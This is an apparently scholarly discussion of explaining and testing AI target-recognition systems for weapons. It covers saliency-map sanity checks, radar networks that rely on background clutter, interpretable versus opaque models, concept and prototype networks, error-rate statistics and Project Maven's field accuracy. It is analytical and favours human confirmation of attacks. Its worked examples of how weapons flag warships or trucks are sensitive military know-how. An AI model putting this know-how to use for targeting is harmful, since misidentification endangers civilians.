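*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) matches heat maps to questions such as "Why sports car and not convertible?" It tests a map by removing the marked regions in steps of 10% and checking whether they were critical for telling the two classes apart. A targeting analyst would probably learn more from "why an armoured carrier and not a bus?" than from "why an armoured carrier?", because large wheels and a long body raise the scores of both classes.

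### Concepts and features inside the network

Each heat map explains the network's output for one picture. Some researchers instead try to find out what the network's internal numbers represent. In one approach, they choose a concept such as "dirt track", collect pictures with and without it, and find the direction in one layer's numbers that best separates the two groups. They then measure whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "military vehicle". This gives a number for each concept. The method can reveal a reliance on dirt tracks only if somebody thinks to test for them.

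A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features in a layer's activations without needing a list of concepts. It is trained to represent the activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands, and to reconstruct the activations from those features. People name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. In 2024 and 2025, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to large vision transformers, including models of the DINO family. The reconstruction is never exact, so the dictionary misses some of what the network computes. Two training runs can also produce rather different dictionaries.

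Work on radar networks has been more modest. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, recorded which 20 filters in each layer responded most strongly to each type of vehicle. The lists differed more between types in deeper layers. On MSTAR, the differences were 5 to 15 times as large as those between random groups of images. The filters also became specialised by the direction the vehicle faced, although training did not reward this.

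A radar image of a vehicle consists mostly of separate bright points where its surfaces reflect the beam strongly. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) rewrites a network's deep features as combinations of such points, each with a physical description, so the final score is a sum over them. It reports accurate recognition on four benchmarks. However, a list of reflecting points does not by itself identify a part such as a turret or wing. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a representation that links the points to an aircraft's parts.

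### The ground around the MSTAR vehicles

The grass around the MSTAR vehicles appears in the radar images as speckled clutter. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images had in common. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

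Belloni and colleagues' network labelled 98% of the test images correctly. To check it, they divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and blacked out these regions in every combination. With the clutter hidden, accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as with the vehicle hidden (27%). The network recognised the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft vehicle, 99% of the time from the vehicle alone. But it recognised the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier, 70% of the time from the clutter alone and only 6% of the time from the vehicle alone.

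These figures may exaggerate the role of the clutter, because the network had never trained on images with parts blacked out. Belloni and colleagues also point out that radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the pixels around the vehicle may contain real information about its shape.

Shaya addressed the first problem by training new networks on masked images, blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide MSTAR image and leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still labelled 73.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With a smaller black square of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy rose only to 74.9%. Uncovering the ground closer to the vehicle would probably have helped more if bounced echoes were the main cue.

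This experiment shows that the clutter is enough to identify most of the vehicles, but a network that can also see the vehicle might ignore the clutter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight ordinary networks used it. They calculated Shapley values for the three regions, which takes only eight combinations, and filled hidden regions with noise because a black patch resembles a shadow. Four of the eight networks illustrate the range:

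| Network | Clutter's share | Vehicle's share | Shadow's share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Someone choosing among the eight networks by test score would have picked ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most accurate, even though it relied most on clutter and least on the vehicle.

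*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, concludes from heat maps that clutter plays no role in a network trained on MSTAR. This may be true of that network, but Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on the same data and came to the opposite conclusion, and all eight networks that Li and colleagues measured had a clutter share of at least 27%. The experiments that hid parts of the image seem the stronger evidence, since a heat map with its bright area on the vehicle cannot show how the network would respond if the ground were hidden.

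Part of the cause is how the military laboratories collected the images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists three of the ten vehicles under one collection and seven under another. But a network that could recognise only the collection would have to name one type for each, and would score no better than 20%. To reach 73% it must pick up finer differences. Li and colleagues found one in the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle, a ratio that was characteristic of each type and nearly the same in the training and test images. When they randomised it, the clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

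The newer benchmark of civilian vehicles has the same weakness, despite its more varied surroundings. With the vehicle blacked out, Shaya's network still labelled 63.3% of the images correctly under matched conditions, against 2.5% for guessing. A control network that received only the position of the black square scored 5.2%, so the placement of the vehicle explains very little of this. Shaya then trained networks on two kinds of surroundings and tested them on three others:

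| What the network received | Familiar surroundings | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background alone | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle alone | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better in new surroundings when the background was removed. Pretraining on radar images did not reduce reliance on the background either. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary network on whole MSTAR images at 99.1%, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary network. Shaya suggests, without testing it, that reconstructing hidden parts of radar images may teach a model a lot about terrain.

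Schumacher and colleagues found the problem before any of these explanation methods existed for neural networks. Heat maps and Shapley values later showed which vehicles and networks it affected. The most direct evidence came from the simplest experiment, removing the vehicle from the image and checking whether the network could still name it.

### Maps that ignore the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If the weights are replaced with random numbers, the network no longer recognises anything, so an explanation of its output should change too. They randomised all the weights at once, each layer on its own, and the layers cumulatively from the last back to the first. Separately, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those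 of a properly trained one.

Several popular methods failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values at each step, produced similar maps throughout the cascade, while gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed greatly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For a picture of the digit zero, most maps looked much the same whether the network had trained on correct labels or on shuffled ones. A method that mainly traces outlines would behave this way. A person may be convinced by a map that highlights the outline of a tank under the label "tank", but such a method would highlight the same outline for a network that had learned nothing.

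*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found a weakness in the test itself, which is that its results depend on the pictures used. If each picture contains one object on an empty background, a map can hardly mark anything else, whatever the network. So the researchers put two objects in each picture, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps now marked the object that determined the label and differed clearly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient map both passed.

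Recent papers still use the checks but rely on them less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the weight test on its new mapping methods as one of several diagnostics and acknowledges the test's shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the checks to detectors, which need a separate map for each box they draw.

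### Testing whether a map is faithful

Passing the sanity checks shows that a map depends on the network, but not that the marked areas produced the score. The usual test for this is a deletion curve. The software hides regions in the map's order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. In the invented example, hiding the background first lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.30, while hiding the vehicle first lowers it only to 0.60, so a map that ranks the background higher does better on this test. An insertion curve does the reverse, adding regions to an empty picture.

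When part of an image is hidden, the network's score may drop because that part mattered, or because the network was not trained on images with blacked-out areas. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews attempts to separate these causes. Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network each time, and found that several ranking methods did hardly better than a random ranking. Other researchers found that filling the gaps with a fixed value distorts the results. The results also depend on the size of the hidden patches and on whether the test tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct one.

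Bauer and colleagues made the broadest test on radar images. They trained six networks on simulated images of ten types of military vehicle, tested them on real images, and computed maps with nine methods for 400 images. To measure faithfulness, they hid sets of pixels and calculated how closely the importance the map gave those pixels matched the change in the score. Plain gradient maps did poorly on all six networks. Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, appeared faithful only for the two EfficientNet networks, while feature ablation, which hides small squares in turn, appeared faithful for all six. MNASNet, one of the smaller networks, scored low on faithfulness with most methods but much higher when the software multiplied the gradient by the pixel's brightness. Bauer and colleagues recommend using many methods and measures together, which is sensible in a laboratory,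 but an operator who receives a single map cannot tell whether another method would have marked a different place.

They also warn against judging a map by whether it marks what an expert would expect. A map with its bright area on the grass may be faithful if the network uses the grass. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a similar case, in which Grad-CAM marked the lower left corner of a wafer although the defects were in the centre. The paper takes this as a sign that Grad-CAM failed, but a separate test is needed to tell whether the network really did use the corner.

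Studies of radar, infrared and aerial images differ in how thoroughly they check their explanation maps. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) compared six methods on MSTAR, using measures of fidelity and sensitivity and a subjective rating from 1 to 10. *IRASNet* (2024) used SHAP values to show that a network trained to suppress clutter relied mainly on the vehicle and its shadow, so any error in the SHAP values would carry over into that result.

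Other papers compare the maps with what their researchers expected. *Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025) drew heat maps for a network that finds faults in infrared images of solar panels, and related them to the physics of heat. The maps were for correctly classified images, although users most need to understand the errors. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used Grad-CAM to examine a network that detects computer-generated satellite pictures, and noted that the maps showed limited awareness of the whole scene, as expected. Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that merely traces outlines can also match expectations. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, and that explanations tend to mark whatever stands out in the input, whether or not it helps with the task.

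### Where the network responded, and why

Even a faithful heat map shows only where in the image the network responded. A bright area on a vehicle's front may mean that the network responded to its shape, its temperature or a reflection from one metal corner, and each of these would lead to different errors on the next vehicle. *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues) makes a related point about radar images, that such a map shows the important regions for one recognition but cannot show how they shift as conditions change.

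*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a heat map helps an operator identify a ship. The classifier is uncertain, giving 28% to "training ship", which counts as civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which counts as military. The software then makes a heat map with RISE, which hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the hiding patterns, weighting each by the score it produced. The map for the military classes highlights the harpoon of what is actually a whaling ship. The operator concludes that the harpoon wrongly raised the military score and confidently decides what kind of ship it is.

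The map in this story only marks a spot on the bow. The operator, who knows what harpoons and deck guns look like, inferred that the network confused a harpoon with a weapon. This is a good guess, and the operator could have identified a whaling ship from the harpoon without any map. But if the network had responded to the shape of the bow instead, the map might have looked much the same, and the operator would be wrong about which other ships the network would mislabel.

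Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the question, lets the person act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true. For example, a physics teacher and a car dealer need different answers to "Why is that car red?" The harpoon map is relevant to an engineer who wants to know which pixels raised the score, but the operator needs to know whether the ship is military. The map only helps the operator guess, and nothing in the scenario tests whether the guess is true. A simple test would be to replace the harpoon in the picture with plausible deck and run the classifier again. If the score for "patrol boat" stayed at 20%, the harpoon was not the reason for it.

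## Choosing between readable and opaque models

The operator with the harpoon map had to guess what the network had responded to. Another option is to choose a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose computation a person can follow, instead of opaque models with explanations attached.

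An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be a complete copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. Every explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

Even close agreement between an explanation and a model does not show that they work the same way. Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial score, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and used race as an input, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

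The argument is strongest when somebody must rely on the explanation of a single output. It has less force against the MSTAR experiments, in which engineers learned something true about their networks without a description of the whole computation. Rudin partly accepts this, writing that even explaining an opaque model would have revealed that a chest X-ray network relied on markings unrelated to the lungs.

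### Whether accuracy has to suffer

An opaque model might still be worth using if nothing else were accurate enough. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, gives the usual view that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that draws the trade-off as a smooth curve, because the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes.

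Rudin's claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or speed. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest from age, sex and number of past offences. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary model that uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its maker published it, so the comparison doesn't show that a short list of rules can match a neural network.

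*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable and opaque models on seven structured datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The better of two simple models, a decision tree and logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), scored 0.015 to 0.042 below the best opaque model on five datasets, and 0.10 and 0.19 below it on the other two. The XNNTab model, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, scored within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six datasets and 0.06 below it on the seventh.

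Other evidence suggests that interpretable models are only slightly less accurate on average. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited margin. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable models on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking, so an engineer has to try several to find one that works.

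Rudin also explains why accurate interpretable models might be common. Many different models usually fit limited data about equally well, and a large enough set of such models probably contains a simple one. The eight radar networks in the clutter experiment illustrate the first point. They had similar accuracy on MSTAR, but the ground's share of the score ranged from 27% to 50%. Models that perform equally well on a test can therefore behave very differently elsewhere, which is a good reason to prefer one that people can read.

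### Learning a rule from radar tracks

Weapons also use structured data. An air defence system's track consists of a few meaningful numbers, including speed, height, course and the reply to an IFF query. Software could learn a rule from recorded tracks, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The software, rather than engineers, would choose the questions and their limits.

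To keep such models short, Rudin's method looks for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

If *λ* is 0.01, the software adds a rule only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples, which is more than 100 tracks in a set of 10,000. Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 were friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The software would leave out a rule to protect them, because it would correct at most 20 tracks. Someone reading the finished list could notice the gap and add the rule by hand, or engineers could count such errors more heavily. With a neural network, the same gap would probably go unnoticed until a test or an accident revealed it.

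Armed forces have a reason to keep models unreadable, since an enemy who knew a model's rule for identifying targets could try not to match it. Rudin answers a similar worry about credit scores by pointing out that, if the scoring model is well designed, people improve their scores by becoming more creditworthy. That answer doesn't apply to weapons, because a tank can avoid matching the rule and still be a tank. However, an armed force can use a short, readable rule and keep it secret from everyone except crews and reviewers.

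### Concept bottlenecks

The case for interpretable models is weaker for raw images. A rule like "pixel 4,312 is brighter than 90" means nothing to a person, and it stops working when the vehicle moves. Rudin acknowledges that short rules make no sense for pixels and that deep learning has made image analysis much more accurate. She hopes developers can build interpretable steps into the networks.

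A concept bottleneck model does this in two steps. A network first scores the image for named concepts, and a simple formula then computes the label from those scores alone. Suppose that the concepts are "turret", "tracks" and "cargo bed", with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and that the formula is

4 × turret + 2 × tracks − 3 × cargo bed − 2.

The result is 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92 for "armoured vehicle". A reviewer who sees that the "turret" is a rolled tarpaulin can set its score to 0, which lowers the result to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23.

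This only works if the turret score depends on the turret. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this on a standard dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as "curved beak". A classifier given only the attributes that people had recorded for each photograph identified at most 37.5% of the species correctly. Concept models given the photographs scored between 58% and 77%. Noise in the recorded attributes may explain part of the difference, but much of it probably comes from information that the concepts do not express.

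Some models let this information bypass the concepts. The concept embedding model, for example, also passes a list of unnamed numbers to the last step. It scored 76.9%, but a classifier given only its visible concept scores scored 69.7%. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy compared with opaque networks, and that adding such side channels narrows the gap but makes the model less interpretable.

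The concept scores can also carry hidden information. Developers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is outside the picture. A network can then recognise the species and simply list its typical features. When Saralajew and colleagues limited each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy with which the species could be predicted from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the scores for wings and tails often came from the head. In a concept embedding model, blurring the part that a concept named lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

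A military version could fail in the same way. If every ambulance in the training set carried a red cross and no troop carrier did, the network could learn to score "red cross" from the shape of the vehicle. If medics then painted a cross on a troop carrier, the score might be 0.03, and a reviewer who trusted the concept's name would believe the vehicle was unmarked. Recording what is visible in each training image would reduce this problem. Doing this made the bird model's scores depend less on the head, but scores for tails and legs still rarely came from the right place.

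### Concepts for vehicles seen from above

Labelling every image with concepts is slow, so some developers instead use scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a phrase. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) does this for vehicles, aircraft and boats. Three of the four researchers work at the French defence company Thales. The team drafted 73 concepts with the help of a language model. Some describe the object, and others an area around it ten times as wide and ten times as high.

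The model labelled 87% of the objects correctly with about three concepts per class and 96% with ten. The researchers then trained a version to reproduce the scores of an opaque detector. It gave the same label as the detector 88% of the time with three concepts and 93% with ten, but these figures include cases where the detector's label was wrong.

If an analyst uses this version to explain the detector, it has the problem Rudin describes, because it is a copy that is wrong in 7 to 12% of cases. If it replaces the detector's classifier, as Bénard and colleagues propose, its concept formula actually determines the label. However, an opaque network still finds the objects, and CLIP, which is also opaque, still scores the concepts.

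In one example the model labelled an object a vehicle mainly because of the road around it and a "white blurry shape on darker background". The phrase is probably accurate, because some cars in these images are only a few pixels long, but it would also fit a tent. A reviewer can at least see that the model relied on the road, and object to that. The explanation also depends on the formula that combines the concepts. On a similar dataset of satellite scenes, the usual weighted sum counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake, while Bénard and colleagues' formula, which adds up a curve for each concept, did not.

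### Prototype networks

Rudin's own example for images is the prototype network, which she helped to develop. It compares parts of an image with parts of its training images, so the explanation for a label is "this looks like that". Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested three designs. In the original one, ProtoPNet, an ordinary network turns the picture into a grid of seven by seven cells, each holding a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The software calculates the squared distance *d* between the prototype and each cell, and converts it to a similarity,

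ln((*d* + 1) / (*d* + *ε*)),

where *ε* is a tiny constant. If *ε* is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4 and a distance of 4 gives 0.2. Only the best-matching cell counts, and the class score is a weighted sum of these best similarities. During training the software replaces each prototype with the nearest patch of a real training image, so a person can look at it.

ProtoPNet correctly identified 70% of the birds and 83% of the cars, which came from 196 models. PIPNet, a newer design, reached 74% and 86%. Rudin writes that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they are built from, while Schlinge and colleagues write that opaque models typically do better on images. Schlinge and colleagues trained all three designs differently from the original papers and expected lower scores, so their figures don't settle the question.

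They also found that these networks are less readable than the slogan suggests. For a typical bird, about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had a similarity more than a tenth as high as the strongest one, so an explanation that shows the top five omits most of them. PIPNet used about 68, still a long list for a person with 45 seconds. Some prototypes represent background. An engineer who found that a "tank" prototype was a patch of dirt track would have learned something that an ordinary network does not show. But a heat map marks where in the image each prototype matched, so the doubts about heat maps apply here too.

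### Radar models built on scattering

With radar, software can describe each bright point in an image by its position, strength and type of reflector, because physics predicts how simple shapes reflect radio waves. For example, the echo from an inside corner where flat plates meet gets stronger as the frequency rises, while the echo from a sphere stays about the same.

Engineers have used these points in two ways. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* keeps the deep network and translates its features into these points. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) replaces the usual convolutional layers with a module that extracts scattering information from small areas, then combines that information into parts of the target without using labelled parts.

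Reflecting corners keep their meaning better than a concept like "curved beak", because they mean the same thing whatever the training labels were. But civilian machines such as diggers have them too. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* says that speckle easily disturbs the usual ways of extracting scattering points, which also miss weak but real reflections. An explanation could therefore list a point that is only noise. Accuracy on familiar images would reveal little about this. Comparing models in new surroundings would be more useful, since an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy fell there from 96% to 17%.

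### The types of model compared

Concept, prototype and physics-based models are hybrids that combine a readable step with a learned one. The table gives rough tendencies, and individual models can differ a lot.

| Model | Input handled | Readability | Ease of testing | Unfamiliar input | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A few measured values, such as speed and height | Complete | Easy to check line by line, harder to foresee every situation | Labels any harmless object that meets the rules as a target | Very little |
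| Templates | Images close to a stored view | High, since the matching pixels are visible | Fairly easy for each stored view | Rejects poor matches, but a lookalike can pass | Little, but grows with the number of templates |
| Decision trees | Structured data | Complete if small, poor with hundreds of branches | Easy | Puts every object into one of its branches | Very little to run, though finding the best small tree can be slow |
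| Neural networks | Images, radar and sound | Very low | Needs many examples from each condition of use | Can give an unknown object a high score | From a small onboard processor to a server |
| Hybrids | Images and radar | Partial, since the last step is readable but the scoring of parts often is not | Harder, since testers must check the parts as well as the label | Similar to the network inside, though strange part scores may serve as a warning | Similar to the network inside |
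| Language models | Text, and images in some versions | Very low, and written reasons may be unfaithful | Hardest, since each wording of a question can change the answer | Can name objects outside any fixed list, but can also invent details | Usually a server |

### A warship at sea and a truck in a town

Suppose an overseer must decide whether a weapon may use an opaque network that flags 95% of its intended targets and 5% of everything else. Under one proposal, the weapon would look for warships in a patrol area far from the coast, and under the other, it would look for military trucks in a town.

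In the sea area, 40 vessels pass in a week, four of them warships. On average the network correctly flags 3.8 warships and wrongly flags 1.8 civilian vessels, so 68% of its flags are right. The overseer can add a readable rule that uses measurements the network does not have, such as "longer than 100 metres and not broadcasting". Radar can measure a ship's length, and most large merchant ships must broadcast their identity by radio. If nine in ten warships meet the rule and only one in ten civilian vessels does, and if the rule's errors are independent of the network's, about 95% of the flags on vessels that meet the rule are right.

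In the town, 5,000 vehicles pass in a week and 25 of them are military trucks. The network correctly flags about 24 and wrongly flags about 249, so 9% of its flags are right. Also requiring flagged vehicles to meet a similar rule about length and speed doesn't help, because the civilian vehicles that the network mistakes for military trucks are mostly trucks too. If nine in ten of those civilian vehicles meet the rule, as nine in ten military trucks do, the share of correct flags is still 9%.

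The network's error rates are also more likely to hold at sea, because open water looks similar from one day to the next, while towns differ from each other and from the training images. A person usually has time to check a ship, which covers 37 kilometres in an hour at 20 knots, but a truck can turn into a side street within seconds. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a truck often becomes one only through its use, which the sensor doesn't record.

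Wood (2026) writes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the same drone can be trustworthy for one mission and not for another. He adds that a system can reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without taking nearby civilians into account. A truck in a market may be an unlawful target even when it is correctly identified, so a better classifier would not solve this problem.

Even at sea, the overseer should want a person to confirm each attack, because the one flag in twenty that is wrong could be a ferry with a thousand people on board. The approval would also have to be limited to the patrol area. Near a harbour there would be fishing boats that are not broadcasting either, and the network's figures would be closer to those for the town.

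Rudin suggests that nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, that anyone who introduces an opaque model must report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. That comparison would help this overseer. At sea, it might show that length and broadcasts alone do nearly as well as the network, in which case the network adds risk for little benefit. In the town, it would probably show that no interpretable model comes close to the network. A supplier could present that as a reason to use the network, even though the network would still be wrong about nine flags in ten.

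## Testing a model's behaviour

The overseer who compared the sea area with the town took the network's two rates, 95% and 5%, as given. Rates like these come from tests, in which people run a model on inputs whose correct labels they already know and count its mistakes. Testers can do this without understanding the model, so the method works as well for a neural network as for a six-line rule. The count's reliability depends mostly on how many inputs they tried and how closely those inputs resemble the ones the weapon will receive.

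### Counting right and wrong labels

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training. Testers usually sort the results into a table, called a confusion matrix, which compares what each object was with the label the model gave it. An invented test on 1,000 pictures might give these counts:

| Actual vehicle | Labelled military | Labelled civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
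| Military | 188 | 12 | 200 |
| Civilian | 32 | 768 | 800 |

The model found 188 of the 200 military vehicles, a recall of 94%. It wrongly flagged 32 of the 800 civilian ones, a false-positive rate of 4%. Of the 220 vehicles it flagged, 188 were military, a precision of 85%. It labelled 956 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, an accuracy of about 96%. A supplier who reports only one of these figures can pick the most flattering. Precision and accuracy depend on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are military, which is one in five here. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to another road more easily, provided the vehicles there look like those in the test.

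All four figures change if engineers raise or lower the threshold score for a flag. A test result therefore applies in the field only if the test used the threshold that the armed force will use.

Testing a model also requires correct labels. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the program's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results, and the agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. If 3% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model appears to be wrong 3% of the time, so nobody can use that set to confirm an error rate of 0.1%.

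Other vision models lose accuracy in new surroundings, as the radar networks did. R&D World describes one whose precision fell from 94% in ordinary testing to 80% on data from outside the original sample, while its recall fell from 85% to 14%. Most of its detections were still right, but it missed about six objects in seven. Testers can expose this weakness by keeping all pictures of some places out of the training data, not just random pictures.

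### How many trials are enough

If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if testers see no errors in 300 trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error. On the road where 1% of the traffic was military, the false-positive rate had to be about 0.05% for 95% of flags to be right. To confirm a rate that low, testers would need about 6,000 civilian vehicles with no false flags, or about 9,500 in total if there were one.

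The calculation assumes independent trials, but successive frames of one truck are not independent. If 300 pictures show only ten trucks, and the model gets either all or none of the pictures of each truck right, the testers have in effect ten trials. Ten successes show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

An average error rate can also hide a condition in which the model does badly. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 test pictures, the result supports an overall error rate below 0.1%, but if only 60 of those pictures were taken in snow, it supports only an error rate below about 5% for snow. Testing every combination of five kinds of weather, four times of day and three kinds of terrain with 300 pictures each takes 18,000 pictures, and an army rarely has that many labelled pictures of enemy vehicles.

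Simulated pictures cost less than real ones, but a network may respond to them differently, as Inkawhich's radar experiment showed. The statistics also don't show how the network would perform against an enemy who deliberately chooses conditions that the testers left out.

### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers group a model's outputs by score and check what share of each group was correct. These invented results cover 1,000 labels:

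| Average stated confidence | Labels | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 3 points |
| 65% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 150 | 102 | 68% | 7 points |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 points |
| 95% | 450 | 378 | 84% | 11 points |

This model is overconfident throughout, and most of all where its scores are highest. A target profile that requires a score above 0.9 would accept the 450 labels in the last row, and 72 of them are wrong. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the labels:

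0.10 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.45 × 11 = 8.8 percentage points.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and that a simple correction works well. Engineers divide all the class scores by one number before softmax, choosing the number that fits best on examples held back from training. The scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 in the earlier example gave the tank a share of 0.66. Dividing them by 2 lowers that share to 0.50. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't remove any errors.

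A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in the cases that matter. Suppose it gives 1,000 labels a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. If 900 of the pictures show paved roads and the model is right on 855 of those, it is right on only 45 of the 100 that show muddy roads. A commander who reads "90%" for a muddy road should expect the label to be right less than half the time. The number used to correct the scores also comes from one set of pictures, and it may not suit another country or season.

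### Maven outside the desert

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Maven is the military case with the most published figures, although nearly all of them come from journalists and anonymous officials.

Early reports of Project Maven's accuracy conflict. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Defense One reported that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because a model can find 80% of the vehicles in a scene and still be wrong in most of its detections if it also flags enough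 rocks and trees. Manson told Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the algorithms mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus, and that operators stopped using them.

Maven also had successes. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that when the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. That speed is an advantage, but this is one video, which the team had reason to pick because the analyst had been slow.

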